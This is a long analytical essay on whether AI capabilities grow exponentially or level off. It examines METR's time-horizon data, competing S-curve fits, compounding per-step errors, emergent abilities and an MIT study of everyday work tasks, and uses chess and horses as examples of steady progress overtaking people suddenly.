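The S-curve fits closely, with a typical error of about five minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimises the squared error in minutes, while METR minimised the error in logarithms, where being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. When error is measured in minutes, errors on recent models count for much more. An estimate double GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds about 29 to the total squared error, whereas one just 10% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds about 300. The inflection date therefore depends mainly on a few models from 2025.

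The S-curve also has an extra parameter, its ceiling. If someone fits both curves by the same rule, an S-curve with a high enough ceiling can always match the exponential, and it will usually fit the data slightly better even when growth is exponential. Only predictions for models outside the sample can show whether the ceiling is real.

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but their inflection date implies one, because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the original tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes that July. Doubling those values gives a ceiling of roughly 190 to 220 minutes.

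Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling, at 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR published that value on 19 December 2025, but the paper, dated 9 February 2026, does not include it among its 15 values. This one result does not settle the matter, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's value of 12 hours is over three times the ceiling, but METR measured it on the newer tasks, which raised GPT-5's value by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives at most 5.7 hours, which is still less than half of 12 hours but above METR's lowest estimate of about five hours.

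Claude Mythos's result is hard to reconcile with this curve, even with such adjustments. Its 50% time horizon is above 16 hours, a range in which METR no longer trusts the exact number. Time horizons may still level off eventually, but they did not do so where the curve implied they would.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had declared the S-curve refuted much earlier. Its *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that the new models OpenAI and Anthropic released the day the S-curve paper appeared kept to the exponential trend. These were presumably GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizons METR published on 20 February, three days before the reply. Those results are strong evidence against the fitted ceiling, but they don't rule out an S-curve with a higher one. METR notes that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

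### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI's time horizon as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning ability that developers have added since late 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. In simplified form:

time horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

Because the two parts multiply, a new technology can sustain growth after an older one slows, as successive types of engine did for airspeed. The paper proves this for a simple case with several S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Early on, every component grows exponentially and their growth rates add up. The components then level off one at a time, so with three of them the combined growth rate would fall roughly from 3 to 2, then to 1 and finally to zero. Someone who saw only the combined curve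 might mistake a series of separate inventions for one lasting exponential.

When Ge and colleagues fitted this model, they put the base component's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and projected the reasoning component's for 6 June 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so the high value for Claude Opus 4.6 in February doesn't favour either forecast.

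Ge and colleagues acknowledge that all their fits use the same data for estimation and evaluation, that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that the comparison of errors is unfair because the methods minimise different things. They also acknowledge that nobody has verified that the two components multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, without offering a rigorous forecast of their own. A later version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It repeats both results and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

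Under the two-component model, the dispute is about future inventions. Growth will slow if reasoning levels off and nothing replaces it. Extrapolating METR's exponential in effect assumes that a new invention will take over from reasoning, as reasoning did when the gains from larger base models became too expensive. A curve fitted to past time horizons contains no information about the next invention, so fitting more curves cannot settle the dispute.

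### Measurements since the middle of 2026

The evidence from after July 2026 doesn't show a plateau, but it comes from different tests. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses tasks much longer than the old ones. It concludes that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

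METR's study of Anthropic, published two weeks earlier, suggests that the straight-line trend on a benchmark index may have become steeper. On the index Anthropic uses, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress on the ECI as a whole sped up by the same factor from 15 points a year, and a doubling of the time horizon still corresponded to five points, time horizons would double about every two months instead of every four.

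That conversion is speculative, and METR has several caveats about the result itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the public report. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) adds that the public models alone would also fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models Anthropic has not released.

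AIs have done less well on tasks that require judgement. In one of METR's new tests, AIs designed evaluations of other AIs, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but they have no equally quick way to tell whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR's long exponential trend describes tasks that are marked automatically, and these first results on judgement are too few to show what curve progress on such tasks will follow.

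AI has also improved more slowly on work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed for OpenAI's staff with 80% success grew far less than METR's chart would predict. The comparison is imperfect because staff choose those tasks. But a company that planned its work around METR's trend, at a doubling every four months, would have expected task length to double in that time.

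## How steady improvement can overtake people suddenly

AI can improve steadily without causing steady change for the people it competes with. In *Horses*, Andy Jones uses three examples to argue this. Jones, one of the first researchers hired at Anthropic, gave the essay as a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025 and posted it that December.

Jones writes that engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years after the steam engine was invented in 1700. For the first 120 years, this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. In his second example, chess programs gained about 50 points a year for 40 years on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. He writes that a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and that ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

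Jones's third example is part of his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions he used to get had gone, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at what he says is a thousandth of his cost. He hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects much less.

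All three examples are threshold crossings.

### From 10% to 90%

Suppose a machine competes with a person whose ability stays the same, and its log-odds of winning rise by r each year. Its log-odds are −ln 9 at a 10% chance of winning and ln 9 at 90%, so the transition time, in which its success rate rises from 10% to 90%, is:

transition time = 2 ln 9 / r ≈ 4.4 / r years

On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A gain of 50 points a year therefore adds 50/400 × ln 10, or 0.288, to the log-odds each year, so the transition takes about 15 years. To finish in ten years, as in Jones's essay, the gain would have to be 76 points a year.

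| Years before or after equality | Machine's lead in Elo points | Machine's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| −15 | −750 | 1.3% |
| −10 | −500 | 5% |
| −5 | −250 | 19% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| +5 | 250 | 81% |
| +10 | 500 | 95% |

The machine gains 500 points in each decade, but its expected score rises by 5 percentage points in the first decade of the table and by 45 in the second. A short note on Jones's essay, *step changes from steady progress*, describes how people see the machine approach their level slowly and assume they have about as long again before it overtakes them, when little time is left.

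### The chess record

Programs did improve about as fast as Jones says. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated them since 1984, when the best one scored 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing to 2006, when the best program was rated 2,902 and the best human 2,851. The best program's rating therefore rose 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006, which gives a transition time of 13 years.

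The ratings also rose fairly smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten years of normal progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump equaled four years of progress and occurred in 2008, when the Swedish testers introduced faster computers and a much stronger program at the same time. Jones's starting date of 1985 matches Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), but that series relies on the same Swedish ratings, so it does not independently confirm the date.

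His dates are less accurate. If the best program's rating rose in a straight line between 1984 and 2006, it would have been about 2,555 in 2000. Garry Kasparov, rated 2,851, could have expected to score 85% against that program, and 16% against the best program ten years later if the trend continued. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would already have been slightly weaker than the best program in 2000. Jones's example therefore roughly fits the world's best player against a program on an ordinary computer. IBM's special-purpose machine Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997.

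The Swedish association rates programs by playing them against each other, so comparing their ratings with people's is uncertain. Matches against people are a more direct test. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, according to *Chess & Artificial Intelligence*. That score corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points, but six games are too few for a precise estimate.

Draws make the change slower than Jones describes. Elo ratings predict a player's average score, and a draw counts as half a win. A grandmaster who wins 90% of games against computers and draws the rest scores 95%. Computers would have to gain 1,023 points before the grandmaster lost 90% and drew the rest, which would take about 20 years at 50 points a year.

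Programs took even longer to overtake chess players as a group. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882, and a program gaining 50 points a year would take 42 years to cover that range. AI Impacts estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. A single grandmaster's chances against programs could collapse within 15 years, but by then programs had been overtaking weaker players for decades.

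Chess programs could also have overtaken the best human players earlier. *A closer look at chess scalings* reports an experiment that limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could examine per move. On the hardware of 1997, it would have played at about Kasparov's level. The programs available at the time reached that level on ordinary computers only around 2006. Faster hardware also helped less the more computation Stockfish already had. Starting from the highest setting, the first four halvings of computation lowered its rating by 97 points, while the last four lowered it by 899. The steady rise in ratings therefore depended on programmers continuing to find better methods, and finding them all at once could have caused a jump.

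### Horses and questions

Jones's horse figures are less reliable than his chess figures. US farm statistics, which combine horses and mules, give roughly 26 million animals in 1920, 19 million in 1930, 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960. His figure of 25 million horses in 1920 is therefore about right, but the number fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, not the 90% he gives. A fall of nearly 90% took from 1920 to 1960. His timeline is also inconsistent, since 120 years after 1700 is 1820.

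Better engines were only one cause of the decline in working horses. Lorries needed hard roads, which spread in the 1920s and 1930s. Cheap petrol lowered the cost of running an engine, while a horse has to eat whether it works or not. Tractors had to be able to work between rows of growing crops as well as plough. American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and 3.4 million in 1950. Engines became the better choice at different times in different places, which spread the decline over decades.

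The example still supports Jones's main point, which doesn't depend on fast growth. An improvement of 20% a decade is 1.8% a year, or a doubling every 38 years. In the 20 years that Jones singles out, engines would have become only 44% better. A small improvement can displace many horses if it makes the engine the cheaper choice for many jobs at once.

The figures from Anthropic are harder to judge because outsiders cannot check them. If Claude answered 10% of the questions in December and 80% in June, the log-odds that a question went to Claude rose by 3.6 in half a year, 25 times as fast as in chess. Improved ability probably explains only part of this. Claude's answers were also nearly free and immediate, so once they were good enough, many employees had a reason to switch at the same time. The number of questions also grew about eightfold, so most of the questions Claude answers are ones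 that nobody used to ask a colleague.

### Errors that compound

Steady improvement can also cause sudden change in tasks with many steps, where one mistake spoils the result. If an AI gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It has a 50% chance of finishing when n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Chance of completing 100 steps |
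|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts errors tenfold and makes tasks ten times as long feasible at the same success rate. On a 100-step task, success rises from 10% to 90% as accuracy per step rises from 97.7% to 99.9%, so anyone who tested only single steps would see a score that had almost stopped rising.

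*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to reconcile slowing benchmark scores with METR's exponential trend. For the feasible length to double each period, from one step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The accuracy gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2 while the length grows exponentially. The formula also gives grounds for pessimism, because any fixed error rate will ruin a long enough task. How much this limits progress depends on how fast developers can reduce the error rate.

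Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant during a long task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even for the best of these, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

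Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. The researchers showed this by replacing the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long, correct histories better, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 reasoning models did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

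In another test, models had to add as many numbers as possible in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet's about 99.95%, a difference too small to show up on most benchmarks. However, adding numbers is much simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long practical jobs.

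### Is the failure rate constant?

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An AI that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

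If the failure rate is constant, the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found ratios between a sixth and a quarter across models. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a ratio of about a tenth, so a constant failure rate fits it poorly.

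In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis in which the chance of success on a task of length t falls as:

success = exp(−ln 2 × (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AIs and 0.37 for people. When k is 0.6, the 99% time horizon is roughly 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/70, so very reliable AI would be much further off than the constant-rate model implies. Ord considers estimates of the 99% horizon deeply uncertain, because another formula fits the data equally well and gives very different values.

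The value of k also determines how sudden the change is. With a constant failure rate, success on tasks of a given length rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.5 doublings of the time horizon. With k at 0.6, the same rise takes 7.4 doublings.

But a curve that covers many different tasks may not describe what happens within any of them. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some AI, and the other half have one of 1,000 minutes. Its average success rate is 49% on one-hour tasks and 46% on two-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it appears to fall steeply after the first hour because the AI has already failed nearly all the harder tasks by then. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that is constant or even rising within tasks.

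Zhao uses repeated attempts to get around the problem. If the failure rate is constant, an AI is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at one-hour tasks as in a single attempt at a two-hour task. If it is more likely to succeed in both shorter attempts, the longer task must carry more risk per hour. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models on METR's original tasks, the evidence suggested that the rate rises. On the current tasks, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

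Zhao's test requires assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human working time. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test AIs on longer and shorter versions of the same task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length for several models and types of task. Success fell as pⁿ in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task type. In the rest, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed. If developers steadily increase that length, a task just beyond it could go from near-certain failure to near-certain success with very little warning.

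### Catching mistakes

The formula pⁿ applies only if mistakes can't be corrected. An AI that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. Suppose a reliable test checks each block of ten steps, and the AI can retry a block once if it fails. The AI gets each block right 90% of the time on the first attempt and 99% of the time within two attempts, so its chance of finishing all ten blocks rises to 91%. It does only about 10% more work and is no more accurate on individual steps.

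Models that learn to check their work could therefore improve faster than they would through years of slightly better accuracy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. The same skill may explain some of people's advantage on long tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. If their failure rate stayed constant over time, they would succeed on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord notes that averaging over people of different ability could also produce this result.

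The benefit depends on finding the mistakes, which is harder without a quick test. An AI that does not detect its mistakes will not make the second attempt.

### When the finish line moves

Jones compares machines with a fixed human standard, but people improve too. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) found that the best players became markedly stronger in the late 1990s, with personal computers and the internet, and again in the late 2010s, with programs based on neural networks. If human log-odds rise by g a year, the transition takes 4.4/(r − g) years. In chess this makes little difference. The average rating of the top 100 players rose from about 2,600 in 1970 to about 2,700 half a century later, or about two points a year. If a program gains 50 points a year, this lengthens the transition from 15.3 years to 15.9. Human improvement would matter more where people improve nearly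 as fast as the machine, which they would most likely do by using it.

In chess, teams of people and programs were briefly stronger than either alone, but programs then overtook the teams too, according to *ai vs human chess*. Working with programs only delayed the point at which people had nothing to add. In other fields, how long people remain useful alongside machines will depend on what they contribute. A horse supplied only pulling power, so its owner had no reason to keep it once an engine was cheaper. Chess players still have an audience because people enjoy watching other people play. Answering questions was only part of Jones's job, so losing that task does not by itself mean losing the job.

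A stronger objection is that nobody may know how much progress is still needed. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from about 2023, argues that some problems reveal their full scope only as engineers solve parts of them. A driverless car's makers can't learn how it copes with windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it won't drive far enough to meet many fire engines until it can cope with rubbish. When the post was written, driverless cars had covered millions of miles, but one had driven into wet concrete and pranksters had disabled others by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Progress on such a problem also raises the estimate of how much work remains, so forecasts that extrapolate from current abilities predict success too early.

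Chess is a poor guide to problems of this kind because its rules were complete from the start. The post points out that people once thought a machine would have to master thinking in general to play chess well, and then found that it didn't. Hidden scope can therefore also work in the other direction, when a task needs much less than people assumed and machines master it unexpectedly early.

Later events support only part of the post's case. The post described language models' successes as variations on one achievement, since all were tasks a qualified person could do in a few minutes without background knowledge. METR's time horizons have since grown from minutes to more than 16 hours, so task length was a barrier developers could overcome. Background knowledge and judgement are still harder to test. Waymo, which the post mentioned, now runs paid driverless taxis in several American cities,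 but it has expanded one city at a time.

Hidden parts of a problem mostly affect when machines overtake people, but they can also make the change more sudden or more gradual. If a machine's work is worthless until it can do every part of a job, solving the last part can make the machine useful all at once. If a machine can do the job in some places before others, as driverless taxis can, each place has its own threshold, so the overall change is gradual.

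## Whether AI abilities arrive in jumps or rise gradually

Chess programs overtook grandmasters quickly even though the programs' ratings rose steadily. Some researchers have argued that language models are different because some of their abilities arrive in jumps.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. On a typical chart, scores stay at the level of random guessing as models grow, then rise sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised programming tasks as examples. Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities in an appendix, according to *Emergence* (2025).

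Their claim was narrower than many retellings of it. They wrote, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that many abilities improve smoothly with scale, some get worse, and others never rise above chance in any model. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers behind BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, had already proposed separate indicators for smooth and sudden improvement, called "linearity" and "breakthroughness".

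### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute the jumps to "the researcher's choice of metric" (quoted in *Emergence*). A metric that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make gradual improvement look sudden.

Suppose a test consists of sums, and each larger model gets ten percentage points more of the digits right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting a whole answer right is again pⁿ, where p is the accuracy per digit and n is the number of digits.

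| Model | Digits correct | Four-digit answers fully correct | Ten-digit answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 40% | 2.6% | 0.01% |
| B | 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| C | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| D | 70% | 24% | 2.8% |
| E | 80% | 41% | 11% |
| F (largest) | 90% | 66% | 35% |

The share of correct digits rises in a straight line from model to model. When scored on whole ten-digit answers, the first three models appear unable to add, while the last two appear able to. A seventh model with 99% of digits right would get about 90% of these answers right. The same models' scores rise much more gradually on four-digit answers, so the apparent jump depends on the length of the answer as well as on the models.

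A larger test can also detect slight abilities that a smaller one misses. On 100 ten-digit sums, models A and B would probably score zero and model C zero or one. On 100,000 sums, model B would get about a hundred right.

Real models show the same contrast. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the finding that accuracy and exact match jump while the probability a model gives to the correct token changes smoothly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that most apparent jumps also disappear when answers are scored by edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to make an answer correct.

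This helps forecasters, who can watch the smoother measure. But for people affected by the result, exact match is sometimes the right measure. A bank can't use an account number with one wrong digit, so a model that gets 90% of digits right is nearly worthless to it, while one that gets 99.9% right is useful. The model's usefulness rises suddenly even though its underlying skill improves gradually. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, many supposed capability jumps are gradual improvements that cross a threshold, which can be just as disruptive.

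### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Later work has mostly supported the view that progress is predictable with the right measure. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a comparison of 31 language models on 12 benchmarks, in which benchmark scores correlated at about −0.95 with bits per character, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In another project, researchers compared 25 collections of training text and found that, with continuous measures, results on five well-known benchmarks were over 80% predictable from models trained with one ten-thousandth of the intended compute. Such small models would be of little use for prediction if most abilities appeared without warning.

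But a better metric does not remove every jump. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) distinguishes jumps caused by the metric from "true structural breaks tied to loss regimes", for which it cites Du and colleagues (2024). On this account, a model performs no better than chance on a task until its loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls below a certain level. Abilities follow the loss more closely than the number of parameters, so a small model trained on a lot of text can gain an ability before a larger model trained on less.

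A break of this kind is real, but it can be predictable. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, fivefold annual growth in compute lowers the loss by about 7.7% a year. A developer who knew the critical loss to within 2% could therefore predict when the break would come to within about three months. But the first developer to reach the critical loss has no earlier case to learn it from.

A smooth average can also conceal jumps in individual skills. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns discrete skills one after another, starting with those it needs most often. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes the result as smooth overall scaling that masks abrupt transitions in single capabilities. If a benchmark draws equally on 1,000 skills and each new generation of models learns another 100, the score rises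 by ten points every generation, while each skill goes from absent to present in one generation. Someone whose job consists of one of those skills would see a sudden change even though the average rose gradually.

### Breaks from trend in older technologies

Other technologies have had large breaks from trend. AI Impacts looked for them in 37 technological trends and published its results in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once.

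The first atomic bombs are the most extreme example of a jump. They raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by an amount that would have taken thousands of years at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar, so here too, whether there was a jump depends on what one measures.

The rate of ten events in 37 trends exaggerates the risk for two reasons. AI Impacts searched for trends that seemed likely to contain a break, so the trends are not a random sample. Many of them also run for decades or centuries, which makes a large break in any one year much less likely than the total suggests. The study shows that progress is usually smooth and that exceptions can be enormous, but it can't show whether AI is one of the exceptions.

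### The MIT study of everyday work

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, but researchers at MIT FutureTech have tested whether AI progress is sudden or gradual on ordinary work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two extremes. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, then does the same on slightly longer ones. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on short and long tasks together.

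They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into 18,786 tasks. They kept the 63% of tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save a worker at least 10% of their time. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of these tasks, each up to about 150 words long. In one example, the till has failed and a waiter has to write three separate bills by hand for a table of five, with a half-price starter, two tax rates and a gift card.

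The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation graded the answers without being told that an AI had written them. Each worker saw five models' answers to the same example and estimated how long the work would take a person. This produced 60,845 ratings.

The scale runs from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 mean someone would have to redo much or all of the work, and 4 to 6 mean the answer is useful after editing. A 7 is just good enough to use as it is, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. The worker marked one model down for charging the full $6 for the shared starter on two of the restaurant bills instead of splitting it. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

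The researchers then fitted a logistic curve, much as METR does, with T as the task's length in minutes:

log-odds of scoring at least 7 = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T

With a slope of −0.27, making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27. By this formula, models succeed on 63% of one-hour tasks, 57% of ten-hour tasks and 50% of hundred-hour tasks. When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's data, they got −1.08, which is four times as steep. If a model with that slope also succeeded on 63% of one-hour tasks, it would succeed on only 37% of ten-hour tasks and 17% of hundred-hour tasks.

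The curve is flat in many occupations, not just a few unusual ones. In about half of the 22 occupation groups, task length had no statistically detectable effect on success. The steepest slope was −0.39, for personal care and service. The slope was −0.29 for computer and mathematical occupations, which are the closest to METR's tasks, so METR's focus on programming can't by itself explain the difference between the two datasets.

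Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, as expected with a rising tide, but larger models gained most on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine their parts.

### How long the change would take

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. If progress continued at the same pace, by 2030 they would complete 88–97% of tasks at a minimally sufficient level, depending on task length, and 78–91% at a level better than an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because growth in compute may slow.

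The rate behind the projection also gives the time a success rate would take to rise from 10% to 90%, which is 4.4 divided by the yearly gain in log-odds. For the leading models that gain was 0.41, so the rise would take 10.7 years. In the study, the length of task these models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That doubling time belongs with the slope of −0.31 that the researchers found for the leading models alone. Combining it with the slightly shallower slope of −0.27 gives about 12 years instead.

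For METR's tasks, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a doubling time of about four months. Three doublings a year multiply the feasible task length by eight, which adds 0.90 to its base-10 logarithm. With a slope of −1.08, the log-odds of success rise by 0.98 a year, so the transition takes 4.5 years.

The dataset with the faster doubling has the slower transition. Its curve is nearly flat, so doubling the length of a task lowers a model's success rate by only about two percentage points, and a very small improvement lets the model manage tasks twice as long. Mertens and colleagues point this out and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. At the highest quality level, their doubling time is even shorter, at 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes longer to halve.

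The 10.7 years comes from a fitted line and is not a record of what happened. Extended backwards, the line puts AI at 10% success on 1.5-hour tasks in early 2018. GPT-2 appeared a year later, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives it a 50% time horizon of two seconds on much simpler tasks. So either AI improved faster on the 1.5-hour tasks at some point before the study began, or the raters would have accepted some very poor answers. Extended forwards, the line reaches 90% in the autumn of 2028. If AI does reach 90% then, the real transition will have taken less than 10.7 years.

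### Slopes for single models

The slope of −1.08 appears to come from one curve that combines all of METR's models, and combining models makes a curve flatter. For example, if two models each have a slope of −2, but one has a 50% time horizon of five minutes and the other of 500 minutes, their combined curve is flatter than either model's own.

| Task length | Weaker model | Stronger model | Average of the two |
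|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 50 minutes | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| 500 minutes | 2% | 50% | 26% |

The average falls much more slowly than either model's success rate, and a logistic curve fitted to it has a slope of about −1.05. The steeper slope for an individual model would be more useful to a worker waiting for that model to become good enough.

METR fits a separate curve for each model, so the ratio of a model's 50% time horizon to its 80% time horizon gives the slope of its curve. The ratios of four to six in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* correspond to slopes between −1.8 and −2.3. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* lists the ratios for individual models. In the table, the value for Claude Opus 4.6 is calculated from its 50% horizon of 12 hours and its 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and the transition times assume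 that horizons double every four months.

| Model | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Slope per tenfold increase in length | Transition time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.5 | −1.86 | 2.6 years |
| o3 | 4.4 | −2.16 | 2.3 years |
| GPT-5 | 5.2 | −1.94 | 2.5 years |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.6 | −1.35 | 3.6 years |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.3 | −1.37 | 3.6 years |

On METR's tasks, AI would go from a 10% success rate to 90% within about two to four years. Correcting for pooling widens the disagreement with MIT. Mertens and colleagues also fitted separate curves for the models they tested, and with few exceptions these were no steeper than the combined curve. Their models differed much less in ability on these tasks, so combining them barely distorted the curve.

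The flatter slopes of the two Claude models depend heavily on a few failures on easy tasks, so they may not mean that progress is becoming more gradual. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing those failures lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to nine hours and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours, which gives a slope of about −2.1. In the same analysis, a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each, so the differences between models may be mostly noise.

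An extreme case shows how fragile these slopes are. The post about 444 billion minutes compares Claude Opus 4.5's curve with that of METR's human testers to find the task length at which they cross. The slopes were almost the same, so the curves crossed at more than 800,000 years. If properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing would move to 36 minutes.

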